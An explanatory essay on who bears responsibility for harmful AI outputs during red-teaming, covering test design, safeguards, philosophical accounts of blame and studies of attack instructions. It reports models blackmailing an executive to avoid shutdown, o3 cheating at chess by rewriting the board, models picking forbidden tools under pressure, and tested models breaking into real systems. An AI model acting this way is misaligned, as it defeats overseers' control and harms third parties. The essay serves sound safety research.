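# Who Is Responsible for Harmful AI Outputs Produced During Adversarial Safety Testing

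## Adversarial safety testing and the parties to it

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The system is usually a large language model, a program that generates text and can also send email, run code or change files if given access to software tools. Companies test their own models before release, and contractors, government institutes and academic researchers test them too. A successful test produces output that would be alarming in any other setting, such as a forged document or advice on making a weapon. Responsibility for that output is hard to assign because several people worked to produce it, most of them to prevent the same thing from happening outside the test.

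Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. The enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security specialists adopted the term for teams that break into a system to show its owner what a real intruder could do. In generative AI, it increasingly means provoking a model into hateful, false or dangerous output before a user does so, whether on purpose or by accident.

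Testers look for failures on purpose because ordinary use is a poor way to find them. A model may give a harmful answer only to an unusual wording or late in a long conversation, and a developer who waited for that answer to appear in ordinary use might learn of it only after it had hurt someone. Testers therefore rely on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or altered settings to bring out behaviour that ordinary use might not show. An elicited output is a text or action that the model produced because a tester set out to obtain it. It is evidence of what the model does under certain conditions, and who set those conditions matters a good deal when assigning blame.

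### One test from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that handles office email and accounts, and hires a contractor to find out whether the model could be used for invoice fraud.

In adversarial safety testing, the developer chooses which risks to test for. Drawing on their experience on Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* starting from possible real-world damage and working back to the ways an adversary might cause it. They add that the same model poses far more danger when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. The largest developers make part of this choice in advance, in published safety policies. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that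 every policy it first studied in 2024 set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer promises to test for. The lists of risks differ, and testers are less likely to find a risk that their developer's list omits. Among the policies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares, OpenAI's covered biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities, Google's also covered harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA's included unlawful discrimination. Non-consensual intimate imagery received less emphasis across the set.

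The contractor then writes the instructions. There are two levels of instruction, since someone tells the tester what to look for and the tester tells the model what to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and finds that the instructions given to testers vary along thirteen dimensions, including length, worked examples, definitions of the harm and limits on what the tester may do. Anthropic once asked crowdworkers simply to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisations supply a full list of harms with criteria for each. Human testers are often told what not to do. In automated testing, where another language model carries out the attack, the attacking model is often told that it is free of ethical constraints. A test's scope is the set of systems the model may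 touch and actions it may take. In the invented case, the contractor's scope includes only a practice mail system.

A written limit of that kind is only as effective as the test environment, meaning the computers, accounts, tools and network limits within which the model runs. The contractor also builds this environment, a fictional firm whose suppliers, mailbox and bank are all software. Whoever builds it decides whether a message to a supplier goes to a dummy account or out onto the internet, and the model has little to go on except what it can observe and what the tester tells it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a separate research area.

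The developer decides which version of the model to hand over and whether its safeguards are on. The contractor decides how many attempts to make, how long to test, and whether someone monitors the run and can stop it. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks.

Somebody then has to judge whether the output is a failure that anyone could be blamed for. Testers often delegate this to software, and different programs give different results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers, which they had obtained by attacking two older open models from Meta. The share of attacks counted as successful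 ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human labeller put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, but the 112 on which they split included most of the answers that the human had counted as successes (39 of 48).

Some disagreements came from different ideas of harm. A model asked for fake news may write an obviously absurd story, which one judge counts as a success because the model did not refuse and another rejects because nobody would believe it. Other disagreements were errors. One judge flagged 34 answers from the newer model that the human had not counted, and 32 of these were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A developer could thus be held responsible for an output in which its model refused to help. The human labels came from one person, the first author, so they are a reference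 point but may be wrong in places.

The last steps are reporting the problems and fixing them, which may fall to different people. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. The person who types the prompts often controls very little of this process. Gillespie and colleagues describe employees who may be in no position to refuse a testing assignment or speak publicly about the results, several hundred untrained crowdworkers at Anthropic, and more than 2,000 volunteers who attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. The test designer, meaning whoever writes the scenario and builds the environment, is therefore the party that matters for most questions of blame.

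### What a model can do and what it would do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tells or helps it to do it. A propensity evaluation tests how readily a model does something harmful when nobody asks. The two kinds of test can produce identical outputs that mean quite different things.

Suppose the model in the invented case writes a convincing fake invoice. If the contractor told it to write one, the model was following an instruction, and the invoice shows that it has the skill to forge one. If the contractor only told it to make the month's accounts balance, and the model forged the invoice to close a gap, the invoice shows that the model is willing to commit fraud without being asked. If the model normally refuses such requests and the contractor tricked it into complying, the invoice shows that a safeguard failed. Much red teaming is about this third case.

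Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the distinction into mathematics. With a capability, more is always better. The standard model from educational testing gives the probability that a system of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b as

σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is a curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. A propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

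A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits the task tolerates, and A is a scaling factor. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15), and a system that is too reckless or too cautious won't choose it.

They also warn that common propensity scores mix tendency with ability when situations vary in difficulty. A model that never commits fraud in a test may have little tendency to do so, or it may lack the skill. They kept their own test questions easy so that lack of skill would not affect the results.

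*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same problem by making the choice independent of skill. The researchers gave each model two simulated tools that would both complete its task, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned it against the harmful one. The safe tool then returned error messages while the researchers increased the pressure, for example with a deadline or a shortage of resources. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on their measure of how often a model picks the harmful tool. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings. Nobody told these models to do harm, but the designers did block the safe route, so even a propensity result is partly a product of their design.

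Estimating risk requires both measurements, because an ability that a model never uses unasked is dangerous mainly when a malicious user asks for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the science of measuring either is not yet fully mature.

### Why testers remove safeguards

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and refusals that a developer adds to a released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes what developers train into a model from what they place around it. Training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model to give answers that people rate highly, and adversarial training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it. Developers place content filters around the model to screen inputs and outputs, and monitors to look for signs of malicious use.

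Developers often switch off the surrounding safeguards for capability evaluations, because a filter that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could have given one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A model that refuses a task may still have the ability to do it. The success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers also need to know what the model could do for an attacker who bypasses them. Developers' safety policies therefore commonly call for an evaluation before safeguards are added and a further analysis of the remaining risk afterwards.

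Switching off the filters does not undo the model's training, so the model may still refuse requests and will keep its other learned behaviors. To remove most refusals, the developer has to retrain the model or supply a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse.

The meaning of a test result depends on which version of the model produced it. If a model without filters produces a fraudulent invoice, that does not show that the released product would have let it through, but it is some evidence about the developer's training. The same invoice from a helpful-only version is much weaker evidence, because the developer left out the training that would have produced a refusal. In either case, the developer decides whether to remove the protection, unless it has published the model itself for anyone to alter.

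### Harm inside the test and harm outside it

Suppose the model in the invented case sends its fake invoice to a customer of the fictional firm. The customer is software and pays from a simulated bank, so nobody loses anything. The harm appears only in the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did.

Now suppose the contractor forgot to cut the practice mail system off from the internet, and the fictional customer shares its name and address with a real company. A bookkeeper there receives the invoice and pays it. The model's output is identical, but a real company has lost money because of a fault in the test environment. Such cases have occurred. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations.

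Harmful content in a test transcript mostly indicates harm that could happen elsewhere, and it is often a weak indicator. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether anyone could act on it. Reports on these exercises rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could achieve using a web search. A frightening output may therefore add little real danger. Testing can also harm the testers themselves, who may spend hours provoking and reading violent or abusive material, and Gillespie and colleagues call for research on how this affects them.

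### The four candidates for blame

When a test produces a harmful output, people can blame the developer, the test designer, the instructions or the model. The developer trained the model and chose which protections to leave on. The test designer wrote the scenario, set the scope and built the environment. One company often fills both roles, with different teams in each. The model produced the output, but people dispute whether a model can deserve blame for anything.

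There is no such dispute about the instructions. They are a cause of the output, which might never have appeared with other wording, but a text cannot know or decide anything, or owe anyone care, compensation or an apology. Blaming the prompt explains how the output came about but doesn't identify who should have written something else, and that blame passes to the prompt's author.

Automation makes it harder to identify the author of an attack. In one experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to another model, which wrote the attacks, so no person wrote the prompts sent to the models under test. But the researchers had chosen the templates, the harms and the levels of detail, and they conclude that automated red teaming still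 depends on a framing that a human author chose. In the invoice case, that author is the contractor, unless the developer dictated the wording.

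## What it means to be responsible

When people ask who is responsible for a harmful output, they may want to know who caused it, who did something wrong, who owes an explanation or who has to pay. These questions can have different answers, and people who seem to disagree about an AI failure are sometimes answering different questions.

### Cause, fault, answerability and liability

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to whether a harm happened, even without being at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a glass tube, releasing a toxin that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be to blame. A cause can be indirect, so someone who orders a killing is also one of its causes.

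A person is at fault if she acted worse than she should have, given what she knew or ought to have known. Judging fault means comparing what she did with the duties she already had, many of which come with a job. The scientist has to check her tubes for cracks and make sure the room is sealed, even if nothing ever leaks.

Answerability means owing an explanation, above all to the people harmed. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) describes it as having to give one's reasons for acting, which is more than an eyewitness has to do. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Neither condition requires fault. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but the parents have a right to ask him what happened,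 and it would be callous to reply that it had nothing to do with him. He may only need to tell them that he did his best and that it was not enough.

Other philosophers of answerability reject this. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener responds with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid the collision, so the next best thing includes answering for it. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. If he is right, testers who took every reasonable precaution still owe an account to anyone their model harms.

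Liability is a legal duty to pay for, stop or repair a harm. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability a defendant is liable even if it was careful, and under vicarious liability one party, such as an employer, is liable for a wrong that another committed.

In the invoice case, the contractor forgot to disconnect the practice mail system and so bears most of the responsibility in every sense of the word. Suppose instead that the contractor rented the mail system from a hosting company, checked that it was sealed and received written assurance that it would stay sealed. The night before the test, a technician at the hosting company opened an outside connection for maintenance and forgot to close it. The model's fake invoice reached the real bookkeeper, who paid it.

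The harm now has several causes. The technician made a mistake, the contractor chose a customer name that matched a real one, the developer ordered the test, and the model sent the invoice. Only the technician is clearly at fault, though the contractor would be too if contractors ordinarily check invented names against real ones. The contractor is answerable to the defrauded company either way, because it ran the test and had a duty to keep the effects inside the test environment. Liability could fall on the hosting company as the technician's employer, or on the developer if it had agreed by contract to cover losses to outsiders, and the technician might pay nothing.

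### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed only if she had control over what happened and knew what she was doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, requires more specifically that she know the particular facts surrounding her action, be free to decide, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

A party can meet one condition without meeting the other. The technician met both, since he knew about the connection and could have closed it. The contractor had control without knowledge, because it could have postponed the test but had no reason to think anything was wrong. A junior tester who noticed the open connection but had no authority to stop the test would have had knowledge without control. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because people also blame those who should have known. The law develops this idea as negligence.

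Sometimes nobody has enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician or anyone else, and society bears the loss.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the two conditions a red herring in debates about AI. They cite evidence from cognitive science that people face very similar limits on their knowledge and control of their own behaviour. If it is still reasonable to blame people, the conditions cannot require perfect foresight or complete control. A developer is therefore not excused merely because it could not predict exactly what its model would do.

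### The responsibility gap

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. If someone burns down a house with a candle, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operating manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. Matthias argues that machines that learn undermine this arrangement. His argument has six steps:

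1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
2. The maker of a learning machine does not write its behaviour line by line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its maker has to infer its behaviour from tests.
3. The machine's surroundings go on shaping its behaviour after it leaves the maker, who thereby hands part of the control to the environment.
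4. A machine that learns in use does so partly by trial and error, so it will make mistakes that its maker cannot remove beforehand.
5. People often cannot supervise it, because it has better information than they do, acts too fast or would cost too much to watch.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

The first five steps imply that nobody will have enough control over some harms to deserve blame for them. Each of these is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of blame. The sixth step implies that such harms will continue, and Matthias concludes that moral practice and the law must find a way to deal with them.

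One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. In a footnote, though, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. This is a large concession, because someone who could not foresee a particular act may still have decided to release an unpredictable machine where it could do damage.

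The argument fits safety testing only in part. Developers of language models rely heavily on tests to learn how their models behave. But a model's weights usually stay fixed during a test, so it is not learning in the sense of steps 3 and 4, although it reacts to everything it reads. The steps about supervision and necessity fit even less well. A test designer chooses how many copies of the model to run and how fast, and can postpone the test until someone is free to watch. Red teamers also cannot be very surprised when a model misbehaves, since they set out to make it do so, though they may not have foreseen how.

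### Replies that deny or shrink the gap

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If we cannot, and machines are not the sort of thing we can sensibly blame, then nobody is to blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit, so there is no gap in either case.

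Matthias could accept much of this. He also thinks some harms have no culprit, and he worries about how a society should treat them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the gap as an urge to punish someone when there is no suitable candidate. Tigard's argument may show that the urge is unreasonable, but it does not help a company that has paid a fake invoice. The company may care more about compensation, which can be due even when nobody is to blame.

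On Sebastian Köhler's reply, somebody is responsible for more of these harms. In *Responsible AI?*, Köhler (2020) distinguishes between choosing one's own goals and choosing only the means to a goal somebody else has set. If Smith hires Jones to service his car and Jones doesn't do it, Jones is responsible for the fault that goes undetected, because he sets his own goals. If Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's furniture, Jackson is responsible, even though the dog chooses how to do it. Köhler puts current AI in the same class as the dog.

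Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, draws on the duties people already have when they use animals. A trainer who sells a guard dog must train it well enough for the job and warn the buyer of the risks, and the buyer must keep it from hurting bystanders. Designers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog.

Köhler then considers the objection that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. Sometimes this is true, as with the moves of a strong chess program, which hurt no one. Sending out an equally unpredictable armed robot would be reckless, and whoever did so would clearly be responsible for the result. In other cases the system is reliable but not perfect, like most risky tools, and the user's responsibility depends on the size of the risk, the severity of the harm and the care taken. When the risk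 was small and everybody did what they should, Köhler calls the harm an accident and thinks it right that nobody is to blame.

This seems the stronger of the two replies for testing, because it focuses on decisions made before the harm. Suppose the contractor told the model only to balance the accounts, and the model used forgery to do it. On Köhler's view, this does not excuse the contractor, who set the goal and had to consider how a model might pursue it. The view assumes that people set the goals, so it would fit less well if a model acquired unintended goals in training. Whether such a model could itself deserve blame is a separate dispute.

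Kiener argues instead that AI leaves too many people responsible, and that the difficulty is how to deal with them all. If a self-driving lorry hits a pedestrian, those responsible could include the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked it against the rules, the designers of the display and the person on board. His claim is about answerability, so it could be true even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

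### Many hands and the nearest person

If only people can be responsible, we still have to decide which people. Coeckelbergh makes this point in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, and the problem is an old one in politics and engineering. Writing about public officials in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to tell who is responsible for what.

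*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the problem using the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had failed to check them. The ship was also unstable, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Several people were morally responsible for the disaster, so there was no responsibility gap, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed and how far each was to blame.

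A test that goes wrong is usually more like the ferry case than the Mars vehicle case. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) divides responsibility for AI outputs among developers, institutions, users and societies. It adds that dividing responsibility does not dilute it or make everyone equally responsible, since each party influences the output in a different way. The boatman who left the ferry's doors open was no less careless because a colleague failed to check them. Likewise, a developer that supplied the wrong version of a model is no less at fault because a contractor left a network connection open, since each had a duty to avoid its own mistake.

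In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the human operator takes the blame, though she may have had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

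Suppose the contractor assigns one employee to watch forty tests at once, and the model sends its invoice within seconds. The employee had almost no control, because no one could have read forty transcripts and intervened in time. Her manager had control and decided that one monitor was enough. Readers of the incident report may still assume that she was careless, because it lists her as the monitor on duty. If she was asleep or ignored an alarm, some of the blame is hers, but the manager is no less responsible for the staffing.

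### Measuring responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a way to quantify some aspects of responsibility. Under the usual test, something is a cause only if the result would not have happened without it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so by this test no vote helped to cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern avoid this problem with a broader definition, developed by Halpern and Judea Pearl. It counts a vote as a cause if the vote would have been decisive after certain other votes had changed, with further conditions to exclude false causes.

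The degree of responsibility of a factor is then

1/(k + 1),

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. In a 6–5 election, one switched vote reverses the result, so k is 0 and each of the six winning votes scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. Something that was not a cause at all scores 0.

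Suppose the invoice can do harm only if there is an open network path, no live monitor and a model that proceeds. Changing any one of these would have prevented the harm, so each scores 1. If there were two open paths, closing one would have prevented the harm only if the other were closed too. Because that requires one other change, each path scores 1/2. The missing monitor and the model's decision would still score 1 each.

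These scores can add up to more than 1. They total 3 in both versions of the invoice case, and the scores of the six winning votes in the close election total 6. An investigator who concluded that the model was "one-third responsible" because there were three causes would be misreading the scores. A factor's score falls when something else would have brought about the harm anyway, but not just because other factors were also necessary. This fits the claim that shared responsibility is not diluted.

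In the two-path case, a contractor that leaves both paths open oddly gets a lower score for each than a contractor that leaves only one open. Scoring the contractor's single decision not to seal the network avoids this problem. That decision scores 1, because changing it would have closed both paths. Miller points out in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the measure applies to events, and that one has to decide separately which events belong to which person.

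The scores also depend on how detailed the description of the case is. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, each throw scores 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw scores 0. Likewise, two investigators who agree on every fact could assign different scores, 1/2 or 0, to an open path that the invoice did not use.

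Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people played a game of counting triangles and participants judged how responsible each player was for the group's result. A version of the Chockler-Halpern measure predicted these judgments better than a simple test of whether the result would have happened anyway, and better than a model based only on how far each player's count was from the true number. The experiment shows how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they should assign it.

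None of these scores depends on what anyone knew. To account for that, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected her action to have, given her beliefs beforehand. It is the average of the action's degree of responsibility across the situations she thought possible, weighted by the probability she gave each one. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

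Suppose a test designer did not check the network and thought that there was a 10% chance that its single path was open. She was certain that there would be no monitor and that the model would proceed, and a check would have found and closed the path. If the path was open, her failure to check has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it was closed, the degree is 0. Her degree of blame is therefore

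0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

If she had thought the model had only a 50% chance of proceeding, whether or not the path was open, her degree of blame would be 0.05. If she had been sure the path was closed, her blame would be 0, even though her failure to check was decisive.

Chockler and Halpern make clear that their measure ignores intentions and the other actions a person might have taken, both of which matter to moral judgment. They give the example of President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, one would have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. Similarly, the test designer's responsibility would be 0.1 whether the check she skipped would have taken five minutes or a month, though most people would judge her more harshly for skipping a five-minute check.

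The formula also doesn't determine what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know of the danger, so his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. But the danger was well documented, and a doctor who knew about it would have checked the patient's blood pressure before prescribing. Judged by what he should have known, his degree of blame is high. Similarly, if earlier tests had leaked through the same mail system, a careful designer might have put the chance of an open path at 60%, and the test designer's degree of blame would be 0.6 for the same omission. Choosing between 0.1 and 0.6 requires knowing what careful test designers check and what this one had been told.

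## How much of a harmful output the instructions explain

How much blame a prompt's author bears depends partly on how much the wording contributed to the harmful output. Researchers can measure this by changing the wording, keeping everything else the same and running the test again, which is impossible with a human wrongdoer. They have done this both for the instructions that tell an attacker what to look for and for the instructions that tell the tested model what to do.

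### Instructions to the attacker

Feffer and colleagues suspected that red-teaming instructions produce a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. In the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, two tests of the same system for the same harm could have almost entirely different instructions. Most of the thirteen dimensions they identified, such as the testers' expertise or pay, describe the exercise as a whole, so their experiment focused on four features of the instruction text: how precisely it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm.

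The experiment's 45 sets of instructions were versions of five templates that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, rewrote the templates to target harm to autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific one asked how to make the poison ricin.

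The same model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with an automated procedure. The researchers ran every attack against five open models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. They made 22,500 attempts in total and kept 20,812 after removing failed responses. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

They analysed the results with a mixed logistic model, which has the form

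log(p / (1 − p)) = β + specificity + length + examples + definition + u(harm) + u(template) + u(target).

Here p is the probability that an attack succeeds, β is a constant, and each of the four named features adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The u terms give each kind of harm, each template and each target model its own baseline. This reduces the risk of, for example, attributing an unusually effective template's success to length.

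| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Specificity of the harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four effects were statistically significant, though the effect of definitions only narrowly so (p = 0.042). The evidence was strongest for length, and short instructions did better than long ones after adjustment for the other factors. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long ones give it material for a pretext. Medium-length instructions may restrict the attacker without giving it enough material to compensate. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition sets a boundary and may trigger refusals.

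The effect of specificity depended on the harm. More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and harm to autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%), but psychological harm had its highest rate, 22.7%, at the most specific level. On GLM-5.2, the largest open target, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.1% once the instructions mentioned loss of life. The autonomy result is hard to interpret because the researchers' taxonomy classifies copyright infringement as a harm to autonomy. The request in the vague version was for harm to autonomy, while in the most specific version it was for a long passage from a novel, which is arguably a different harm rather than a more precise description of the same one.

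These effects are real but modest. On a standard measure, the four features together explained about 6% of the variation in success, and adding the kind of harm, the template and the target raised this to about 10%. The rest presumably depended on the individual prompts. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instruction choices matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

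That conclusion holds only for the five open models, which were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035, which means a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7. In an analysis of the frontier model alone, length, the strongest predictor among the open models, had no significant effect (p = 0.33).

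The findings on examples and definitions are also less certain than the number of attacks suggests. Nobody deliberately varied these features, which came with only five templates that also differed in many other ways. When a frontier model replaced GLM-4.7-Flash as the attacker, neither effect was significant in the original analysis. Both became significant after the researchers dropped the term for differences between templates, but without it, the analysis treats thousands of attacks from five templates as independent evidence.

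Some of the attacks were so weak that passing them showed little about the target. The first drafts for autonomy harm, for example, included a request to explain climate change and the statement "I'm feeling really maxed out." Feffer and colleagues therefore argue that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that testers should publish or at least describe their instructions. In the invoice case, if a contractor's attackers found nothing, the model might be safe or the brief might be badly written, and the developer could not tell which from the success rate.

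### What counts as a success

The success rate depends on someone's choice of judge and of the score that counts as success. Eight automated judges gave different rates for the same answers, as described two sections earlier. Wan and colleagues also got different rates from a single judge's scores on a scale from 1 to 5: 4.6% of attacks succeeded if a score of 3 was enough, and 1.3% if a 5 was required. The choice of judge also affected which model looked worse. One judge rated the older of Meta's two models easier to attack (4.4% against 1.9%), though this gap could be due to chance, while another rated the newer one easier (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

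Wan and colleagues point out that judging success can involve asking both whether the model followed the prompt and whether the result could hurt anyone. If a judge checks only for compliance, its score measures how well the model follows prompts, so the prompt's author is partly responsible for a high score.

The prompts and categories that testers inherit also matter. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics rather than simply discovering it. They compare two widely used datasets, one that treats harm as a violation of the model's own safety constraints and another that relies on what people judge harmful. Taken literally, the first definition would count fewer failures for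 a developer with looser rules.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a definition of hacking that was too broad. In an experiment on whether models cheat at chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which is fairly clear evidence of cheating. But the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves may just be bad ones.

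Finally, the count depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 64%. One contractor could report that the attack works 2% of the time and another that it will probably succeed within 50 attempts, and both would be right. The 2% figure is more useful for judging an ordinary user's risk, and the 64% figure is more useful for judging what a persistent attacker could do.

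### Instructions to the tested model

In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, only the attacker received the instructions, and the tested models saw only the prompts the attacker wrote. The results therefore show how instructions help an attacker find weaknesses, but not whether a model that misbehaved was doing what it had been told to do. Testing that requires changing the tested model's own instructions.

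The best-known experiment of this kind is the blackmail scenario that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The tested model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads in the inbox that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5pm, and finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair. The model can send email, so it can threaten to expose him.

Lynch and colleagues varied the goal in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which could put the model in conflict with the company's plans, and the threat of replacement by a newer system. Most of the models they tested still blackmailed Kyle when the threat of replacement was the only conflict, with no explicit goal and a replacement that had the same aims as Alex. Blackmail almost disappeared in a control condition with neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. Explicit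 instructions against such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Obedience does not easily explain blackmail in the no-goal condition, since nobody had given the model an aim that required it. But instructions are only part of what a test designer contributes. Even without the goal, the designers still wrote the affair and the deadline, and left the model no better option. As Summerfield and colleagues note, the original researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

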